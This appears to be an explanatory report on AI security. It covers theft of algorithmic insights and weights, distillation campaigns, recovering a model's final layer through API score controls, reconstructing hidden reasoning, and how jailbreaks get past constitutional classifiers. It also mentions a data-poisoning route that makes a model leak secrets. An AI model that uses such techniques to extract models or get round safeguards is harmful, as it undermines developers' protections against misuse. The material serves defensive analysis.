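Their three examples, all now public, come from different stages of a model's development and use. Before training, a company has to divide its computing budget between a larger model and more data, and research published in 2022 moved common practice towards more data. After training, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. Once the model is in use, FlashAttention rearranges its calculations so that the chip reads and writes memory less often.

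### What a two-year lead is worth

Better methods let a developer reach the same result with less computing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. After t months, the share of the original computing still needed is:

share = 0.5^(t ÷ 8)

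Three halvings in two years reduce the cost of training to one-eighth, so a training run that would cost $800 million with two-year-old methods would cost $100 million with current ones.

An eightfold saving is probably too high for most thefts. It assumes that the thief gets everything the field learned in two years and would otherwise have learned none of it. A rival whose own methods were eight months behind would save half the compute. The estimate also stops in 2023, and the rate may have changed since.

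Outsiders can work out some methods from the product. Rivals quickly noticed the idea of models that reason before they answer, for example, but a subtle training trick may not be detectable that way. A company therefore gains most from guarding methods that outsiders cannot see and that rivals are not about to discover themselves.

### Forty-four routes, many of them human

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected judgements from 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Three specialised in human spying and only one in AI research, so the panel was better placed to judge the threats than the burden on researchers.

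The study lists 44 routes to a company's insights. Thirty-eight come from RAND's earlier work on weights, and six are new:

- watching or listening from outside the building
- placing a camera or microphone inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of an employee in a seemingly innocent conversation
- learning them from a former employee
- poisoning training data so that a model later copies secrets to a less secure place

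A photograph of a whiteboard may contain a whole research method, though it wouldn't help someone steal a terabyte of model weights. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers obtained sensitive information just by looking around offices in 91% of attempts, and about half the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

The experts rated several routes as feasible even for amateurs, including deceiving staff, finding exposed passwords and exploiting what former employees know. These routes depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts also considered human spying the most important kind of threat. The published study has no table of their scores and describes the rating method in two different ways, so outsiders cannot check how strongly the experts agreed.

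### Two cases from AI companies

In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom they accuse of secretly recording executives. According to the complaint, as described in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in the executive conference room on 30 September, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The complaint also alleges that the engineer had no authority to enter the room, had asked an office tool where the executives worked and met, and later left a bag containing a similar recorder elsewhere in the building. He has made a first appearance in federal court and is presumed innocent unless convicted.

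The Justice Department says that people regularly discussed proprietary research and product plans in that room, so a recorder there could pick up valuable secrets without anyone accessing the model weights.

In another case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, was found guilty of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded it to his personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The material concerned the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. Some of it falls outside the definition of an algorithmic insight, but an insider could take training methods in the same way.

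A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge left the theft convictions in place but threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing.

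The judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. It still went on for 11 months at one of the world's largest technology companies, and a professional spy would presumably have been harder to catch.

### Five levels for protecting insights

Each of the five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, adds to the weight protections at the same level, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them. A company may still choose different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights.

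| Level | Main additions | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on important computers; confidentiality agreements that cover insights | Very little |
| ISL2 | Managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it; formal exit procedures | Less browsing of other teams' work |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords; background checks; software that looks for unusual behaviour | No personal devices for research; spot checks |
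| ISL4 | Two people needed to open the most sensitive material; separate encryption keys for each compartment | Travel approval, reports on relationships, searches on leaving |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings; government-cleared staff; one top compartment per person | No remote work, travel restrictions, perhaps living on site |

The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compare ISL3 to what defence contractors already do, and think a company would probably need government help to go beyond that level. Secure buildings and vetting programmes take years to set up, so a company that may need them has to start early.

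One ISL3 measure, blocking uploads to unapproved cloud storage, targets the method Ding used. The conference-room recorder would have been harder to stop with software. ISL4 calls for sensors that detect hidden radios, but a recorder that only stores sound doesn't need to transmit anything, so someone has to search the room by hand, including behind the television.

### One training recipe and two teams

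Compartmentalisation means dividing secrets into groups and giving each employee access only to the groups they need. The study illustrates it with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing a model needs. To choose what data to collect next, a researcher on the data team needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, but she does not need the recipe itself.

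| Level | How she gets an answer | What she could give a spy about the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's files | All of it |
| ISL2 | The training team's leader sends her a summary | The summary |
| ISL3 | A cleared colleague writes a summary; software logs the transfer and raises an alert | The summary, with a record that she received it |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer; her copy carries a hidden mark | The summary, in a copy that investigators could trace to her |
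| ISL5 | Two researchers she cannot identify write it, an officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on a storage device | The summary, but not the names of people who know more |

ISL2 costs little and provides most of the reduction in what an insider could betray. The higher levels mainly help against other dangers, such as hacking. At ISL2, the boundary between teams depends on managers' judgement, and a hacker who took over the right administrator's account could ignore it. At ISL4, even a hacker who controlled all of the data team's servers could not decrypt the training team's files.

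None of this protects the recipe from a spy on the training team, who knows it at every level, but compartments reduce the number of people with that knowledge. Suppose each employee has a 0.1% chance of being a spy (an invented figure). If 400 people know the recipe, the chance that at least one is a spy is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. With 20 people, it is about 2%.

The company could also split the training recipe, so that one team knew the training settings, another knew the mixture of data, and a single insider could give away only half. But whoever investigates a failing training run may need to know both halves, because the cause may lie in how they interact. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the ISL5 rule of one compartment per person is particularly hard for AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

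AI tools can also leak secrets between compartments. A coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to someone who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025 researchers showed that an attacker could make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak code and passwords from private projects. ISL4 bans assistants that send code to outside suppliers, but a company's own assistant still needs the same access limits as the person using it.

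### What the measures cost staff

At ISL3, software learns how each employee normally uses the company's systems and flags departures from that pattern. At ISL4, the security team may combine this monitoring with building-entry records, travel, unusual meetings and the contents of messages. Most of the people it investigates will probably be innocent. In a company with 3,000 employees, three of whom are spies, software that flags all three spies and 1% of the honest staff will flag about 33 people, about 30 of them innocent.

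Requiring two people to open a file stops one of them from copying it unnoticed, but not from remembering what it contained. It also leaves researchers waiting for each other. Compulsory holidays are less of a burden, and while an administrator is away, whoever fills in may notice that something is wrong.

ISL4 also includes planting slightly different versions of a secret, such as a training recipe with one altered setting, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source. If the security team is careless, researchers could waste time running an expensive experiment with the wrong setting.

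Travel rules exist because researchers talk easily at conferences. At ISL4, staff need approval for foreign trips and cannot reach sensitive systems while travelling. At ISL5, the company may forbid some trips. But researchers also go to conferences to learn what others have found and to meet people they might hire, so a company that keeps them at home learns less from others' work.

The study does not estimate how much these measures would slow research. Its experts generally agreed that the strictest measures were costly and that strong protection against states was necessary. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption.

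### Openness and nationality

Secrecy also has disadvantages for people outside the company. Google researchers published the transformer, and the rest of the field built on it. The human-feedback method made models more useful and better at following their developers' intentions, so keeping it secret would have withheld a safety technique from other developers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights companies should protect and call the benefits of sharing them "highly contested". The case for secrecy is much stronger for a method that mainly helps people build something dangerous than for one that makes models safer.

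Compartments can also hide danger from staff. An employee who sees only one part of a project may not realise that the whole is unsafe, and an employee who does realise may be afraid to discuss it with anyone outside the compartment. The study includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, but whistleblowers also need someone with enough access to check their claims.

The study would limit the most sensitive insights at ISL5 to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. It does not discuss discrimination, an obvious objection. The rule would exclude honest researchers because of their citizenship and leave a company fewer people to hire for its most important work. Needing approval for trips to "high-risk" countries would especially burden employees with family there.

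Governments defend such rules by arguing that they can check their own citizens more thoroughly and that a foreign state can threaten employees' relatives within its reach. Ding is a Chinese national and the accused OpenAI engineer is Saudi, but two cases, one of them unproven, cannot show how well nationality predicts theft. A citizenship requirement would not have excluded Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, or Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, since both were Americans with security clearances.

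## Copying a model through its answers

Customers can copy part of a model even when the company's staff are loyal and the weights are stored securely. Anyone with an account can send questions and save the answers. Researchers have used such output to calculate some of a model's weights. Far more often, developers use it for distillation, training another model on the answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

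### Calculating weights from the output

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to recover exact weights from commercial language models that they could only query. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. It calculates the scores from a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state:

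scores = W × hidden state

W is the model's final layer, a table of weights with one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden state. The length of the hidden state is the model's width, which companies often keep secret because people can use it to roughly estimate the model's total size.

A model with three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, *a* and *b*, might give the tokens the scores *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*. The scores change with every prompt, but the third is always the sum of the other two. An attacker who collected enough scores would see that only two numbers vary freely, so the hidden state must have a width of two. A real model might have 100,000 tokens and a width of 2,048. Once an attacker has 2,048 independent lists of scores, every further list is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists is the width. The same data reveals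 the final layer, except that its columns are mixed together in an unknown way.

Commercial services showed only the scores of the few most likely tokens, but some let customers raise the score of any token they chose. By raising different tokens in turn, Carlini and colleagues could work out the scores of all the tokens. They recovered the final layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also found the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but kept the number secret at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The changes had a downside for honest developers, some of whom used the score controls to keep answers in a fixed format.

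The final layer is a small part of a model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, which has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the final layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the layers before it, whose calculations are not simple multiplications.

### From answers to a student model

In distillation, a student model learns from answers supplied by a teacher model. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. This kind of training adjusts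 the student's weights to make each token of the teacher's answers more likely.

After distillation, a company that wants a strong model would probably continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts problems many times and the training rewards its correct attempts. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. During reinforcement learning, the student learns nothing from problems it never solves, and distillation increases the number it solves occasionally. A student with a chance *p* of solving a problem at each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts. If *p* is 1%, 64 attempts give a 47% chance of a success to reward. The teacher's answers are therefore especially valuable on problems that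 the student would almost never solve by itself.

The student learns skills that the answers demonstrate, but it does not receive the teacher's weights. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. However, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own research found distillation can help a model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers contain little about either.

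Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible. The filters and account checks remain on the developer's servers, as they do when weights are stolen, and a copier can leave refusals out of the training examples.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

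In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly reached the models through cloud providers, shared subscriptions and "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass on requests and hide where they come from.

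Anthropic published figures for its own models the same month. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators allegedly made Claude write out its reasoning by adding an instruction to each request, then used the results to train Qwen models. Anthropic attributes another 23 million exchanges over the same period to Moonshot. In February, it had counted 16 million exchanges from three companies combined.

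Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training. Some of the forwarded requests contained passwords and other confidential data.

The scale of the campaigns does not justify the conclusion the agencies draw from it, that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' AI development, because the number of requests measures how much a company took, not how much its models improved. Some details of the advisory are also doubtful. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September, months after R1 came out. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the discrepancy.

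Developers everywhere use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models, and AsiaOne notes that it is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models, but breaking a contract is different from theft. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended the technique. They said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete promises. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

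Nobody has published a comparison of the same Chinese model trained with and without the American answers, which would settle this. The case against the fake accounts is simpler, because if operators paid with stolen cards, as Anthropic alleges of the proxy services, that is fraud whatever they did with the answers. Copying also raises a security concern apart from competition. An earlier Reuters review, in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained systems on output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

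### Hiding the reasoning

The text that a model writes while working out an answer is excellent training material, because it shows the method as well as the result. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, measured what happens when a service withholds it, along with other changes to the answers. The experiment used 10,000 questions, a teacher with 14 billion parameters and a student with 7 billion. These are some of the results on 500 maths problems:

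| Change to the answers | Student's score | Score of the answers customers get |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Free rewording | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| 30% deliberately wrong | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| Cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68.2% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only measure that hurt the student much, and it gave no protection for programming, where the student's score rose slightly. Even the 31.4% score exaggerates the benefit, because the student had scored higher before training, and a sensible copier would have noticed the drop and discarded the answers.

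The damage to customers is probably exaggerated too. Jiang's teacher model had its separate reasoning stage switched off, so its reasoning was part of the answer. Commercial models can reason in full and still give the same final answer with the reasoning hidden. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hide the reasoning and show customers a summary, which makes it harder for customers to check how the model reached its conclusion.

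The summaries still reveal a lot. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained a model to write plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a summary. A student model trained on reasoning reconstructed from GPT-5.4 mini's output scored 52.4% on the same kind of maths problems, compared with 16.4% for one trained only on the summaries and answers. Some of that gain may have come from DeepSeek-R1, the open model that supplied examples for the reconstruction. But in another test, on exam questions in science and maths, a student scored 31.6% with reconstructed reasoning, compared with 19.7% with reasoning directly from the weak open model used for the reconstruction. GPT-5.4 mini's answers therefore seem to have contributed to the gain too.

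Javaheri and colleagues tried a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on reconstructed reasoning did about as well as those trained on the real hidden text from Claude and GPT. The student models had at most 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only maths, so the result may not hold for the far larger models that companies train.

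They could make that comparison because a flaw had also directly exposed the reasoning that all three providers hid from customers. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found the flaw and reported it to the providers (*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, 2026). *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described another flaw at OpenAI in October.

Anthropic tested its own summaries by training models on what customers receive. According to ai.rud.is, the summaries clearly reduced what these models gained in programming and hacking, but results in biology were mixed, and Anthropic called the defence "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around it. Javaheri and colleagues point out that this test, like the other published ones they know of, stopped before reinforcement learning.

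### Altering the answers

A service can also leave the reasoning visible but make it bad to learn from. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a method that chooses tokens that are likely under the teacher model but should harm a student trained on them. When Javaheri and colleagues applied it strongly enough to reduce the teacher's score by 10% or 30%, the student did worse at first but almost caught up after reinforcement learning. They think even a 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial service. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method sometimes produced meaningless fragments and switched between languages, and proposes a cleaner variant.

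Gentler rewriting harms customers less. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, report a strong effect on students with no loss in the teacher's accuracy. The effect is smaller in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025), where restructured reasoning lowered a 32-billion-parameter student's score on a mathematics competition from 54.17% to 46.88%, a drop of about two problems out of 30.

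The three American agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected copiers. This protects most customers, but anyone wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it, and so could not appeal the way they could appeal a ban. The agencies say that the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

Developers can also put a watermark in the answers instead of the weights. A student model trained on those answers picks up the pattern, so the developer can later recognise it as a copy. Ma and colleagues detected their watermark with almost no false alarms. This kind of watermark has little effect on customers, but it does not prevent copying either. Javaheri and colleagues add that rephrasing the text often removes such patterns.

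### Finding the accounts

A large set of questions may show whether someone wants to learn mathematics or train a rival model, but a single question rarely does. *RAPID* (2026), a study of image generators, lists signs that a service can look for, including the number, timing and variety of requests, and near-duplicates among them. Anthropic also looks for technical signs that accounts belong to the same proxy network and tries to attribute them to one organisation. It can demand proof of identity, including from honest customers its system flags by mistake.

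At the peak that Anthropic reports, each Alibaba-linked account sent about 860 requests a day, or one every 100 seconds, which is easy to notice. If the operators spread the same traffic over 100,000 accounts, each would send about 30 a day, roughly as many as a fairly busy office worker. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved to another group.

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 exchanges and produces a real improvement in high-risk skills. At 3 million exchanges a day, an attacker could collect that many in about five minutes. Javaheri and colleagues believe that companies mostly recognise distillation campaigns in hindsight.

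Rate limits cap the number of requests from each account. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reasonably treats them as a limit on the copier's total budget. If each account were limited to 100 requests a day, 3,500 accounts could still collect 350,000 answers daily, but programmers who run AI agents would constantly hit the limit. Rate limits can make an operation on Alibaba's alleged scale more expensive, but they hardly affect one that needs only 10,000 good examples.

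Some copiers never send suspicious requests. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded from their users. Those users were using the model normally, so a detector would find nothing suspicious in their requests. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, also considers bought conversations harder to stop than direct attacks. The agencies want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare their records. This could reveal a campaign spread across several services, but it would also mean sharing more information about customers.

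### A superintelligence with customers

If a superintelligence answered questions from the public, rivals could collect its solutions to problems that their own models almost never solve. Distillation seems to help reinforcement learning most on such problems. However, the rivals' models might be too far behind to learn much from the solutions, and nobody has tested a gap that large. A rival would also need a large model and a lot of computing power, so distillation alone would probably not produce a second superintelligence. It could still shorten the developer's lead and produce a very capable model without the original's safeguards.

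Hiding a model's reasoning would help less if the answer itself contained the method. A mathematician who asks for a proof needs all the steps, which can also be used to train another model to write proofs. Even one-word answers can be useful for training. According to Anthropic, Z.AI used Claude to judge other models' output, and a model can learn from such judgements through reinforcement learning without ever seeing Claude solve a problem. A superintelligence could provide a very good training signal even if it only marked answers right or wrong.

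The developer could refuse requests about the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic says Z.AI gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable 5 because of the model's safeguards. Z.AI's staff then turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they considered less protected. If only one company had a superintelligence, copiers it refused would have no other superintelligence to copy, but refusals would also turn away people with legitimate reasons to ask.

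Restricting who may use the model would be safer still. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were closed to the general public, though a small group of approved users is also easier to watch. But according to ai.rud.is's description of Anthropic's August risk report, the company expects tighter customer checks and defences against distillation to make stealing the weights more attractive. A developer that withdraws its best model from public use therefore has more reason to protect the weights better.

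## Stopping misuse by people who have access

A developer can often spot people copying its model because they send so many requests. Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few answers, so the developer also has to judge what each request is for.

### One request, six checks

Suppose a customer asks a commercial AI service for help making a chemical weapon. A service with all the usual safeguards has six chances to stop them:

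1. **Account checks.** The company may ask for proof of identity, or offer its most capable model only to organisations it has vetted.
2. **Input classifier.** A classifier is a smaller AI model that sorts text into categories, in this case harmful and harmless. It reads the request and can block it.
3. **Trained refusal.** If the request reaches the main model, the model will usually decline because its developer trained it to.
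4. **Output classifier.** If the model starts to answer, another classifier reads the answer as it appears and can cut it off mid-sentence.
5. **Later review.** The company keeps records for a time, and software searches them for patterns that no single request would show. Staff read the most worrying cases.
6. **Suspension.** The company closes the account and may warn other companies or the authorities.

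A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets it past these filters. The filters depend on the account checks and suspensions, because a refused customer can reword the request and try again. If each new wording had a 5% chance of working (an invented figure), 50 attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. If the company closed each account after three failures, the chance would be 14% for each account, and the customer would need 17 accounts to make 50 attempts.

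### Training a filter from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers build such filters. They start with a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with buying or purifying restricted chemicals. An AI model without safety training then writes many examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. Software translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks, and the researchers train the filters on the results. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

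The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a subject. A beginner making a weapon would need reliable, detailed help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that a capable group may be stuck on only one or two steps, so a single answer could help it greatly. This is a good objection for trained scientists, and it means a test for universal jailbreaks can miss some of the most dangerous users.

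To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent more than 3,000 hours, with a best estimate of 4,720. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unprotected model, or more than six at a similar level of detail.

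One report looked like a success but actually exploited an ordinary software error. The service kept sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the output. A developer therefore has to test the whole service as well as the classifier.

The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it automatically on jailbreaks that were not in its training data. The model refused 14% of these attempts without classifiers and more than 95% with them. The classifiers made it refuse an extra 0.38% of real customers' requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run it. These results are encouraging, but the 3,000 hours of human testing were spent on the prototype, not on the more practical version.

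### Reading the request and the answer together

Later testing showed that attackers could get past the two classifiers by disguising a conversation so that the request and the answer each looked harmless alone, since one classifier read only the request and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but took 50% more compute to run.

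A cascade of classifiers reduces the compute needed to screen conversations for misuse. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every conversation, passing only suspicious ones to a better classifier. The first classifier can raise many false alarms, because an alarm leads to a second look rather than a refusal.

In the final system, the first check is a linear probe. As the main model writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to get a score for harm. During training, the researchers averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm. The main model already calculates these numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

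If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of conversations.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests flagged |
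|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final system adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model, assuming the old system added about 24%, as it did in the 2025 study.

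The evidence that the final system is harder to jailbreak is weaker than the evidence that it uses less compute. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious jailbreak. If it were only as strong as the cascade, they would have found 1.7 on average, and one or none nearly half the time. The final system also flagged slightly more real requests than the cascade did.

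Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% with one method of disguise and 49% with another. The gap between the two methods worried Cunningham and colleagues, who thought attackers could probably find others that weakened the model less.

### Does it take more effort to beat them?

The time testers need to find a universal jailbreak is a rough measure of progress. In the 2026 study, four universal jailbreaks of the old system took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only one found against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and testers found none against the final system.

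But an hour of a bounty hunter's work is less productive than an hour of a specialist's. No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, while experts working outside it did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has been especially good at finding jailbreaks. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The institute had already made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August risk report indicates that the institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources. Anthropic aims for its own testers to outperform the participants in its bounty programmes, which would still leave them behind the institute.

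Fable's filters did well against known jailbreak techniques. One outside tester sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 published techniques, and Fable complied with none. Researchers at Amazon then found a new technique that made Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, according to the news site DIGIT. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model. Anthropic said other available models could find the same flaws.

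Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure measures how well the classifier blocks a known technique and cannot predict how well it will block the next one. Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people before they use one on a large scale.

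### Ten dangerous requests in 100 million

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. If its filter catches 95% of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, it will flag about 100,000 harmless requests a day and, on average, 9.5 dangerous ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
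|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | About 100,000 | About 99.9 million |

Only about one flag in 10,500 is correct. At two minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take more than 400 people working eight-hour days, and one dangerous request would still get through every two days.

This filter is still good enough to block requests automatically. A customer who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be blocked about once every 50 days, which is annoying but bearable. However, one flag is far too little evidence to justify closing an account or calling the police.

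The company can learn more by counting flags for each account. Suppose one person sends all ten dangerous requests, and five million other customers send 20 harmless requests each. If the company investigates anyone with three or more flags in a day, it will almost certainly catch the dangerous customer, along with about six innocent ones.

False alarms are not random, although that calculation assumes they are. A toxicologist asks about poisons every day, so the filter may repeatedly flag the same innocent person. Counting flags therefore works well for distinguishing a would-be attacker from most customers, but poorly when the other customers are scientists in the same field.

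Counting flags also requires the AI company to keep records, which many business customers dislike. Anthropic at first required all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an alternative in which business customers keep the records in cloud storage they control and, by default, their own staff do any human review. This works better for a bank with one dishonest employee than for a company whose managers are misusing the model.

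### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic addresses the toxicologist's problem by offering the same model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable, but only vetted users can use Claude Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

When Fable's classifiers detect a restricted request, a weaker Claude model answers instead, and the service notifies the customer. At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model through distillation. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic could make them very broad because a weaker answer is less frustrating than a refusal.

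Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions restricted. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Fable 5.1, released in September, relaxed the cybersecurity filter too:

| Request | What happens on Fable 5.1 | Who can apply for fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding symptoms or lab results | Fable usually answers | |
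| Research and development in life sciences | A Claude Opus model answers | Life scientists |
| Finding flaws in software | Fable usually answers | |
| Writing code that exploits a flaw | A Claude Opus model answers | Security teams |

The filters make the model perform somewhat worse for honest users. On a test of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, while Fable 5.1, which is the same model, scored 55.8% with its safeguards on.

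The arrangement continues in the current versions, released in November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can apply for access to Mythos through separate verification programmes for the life sciences and cybersecurity.

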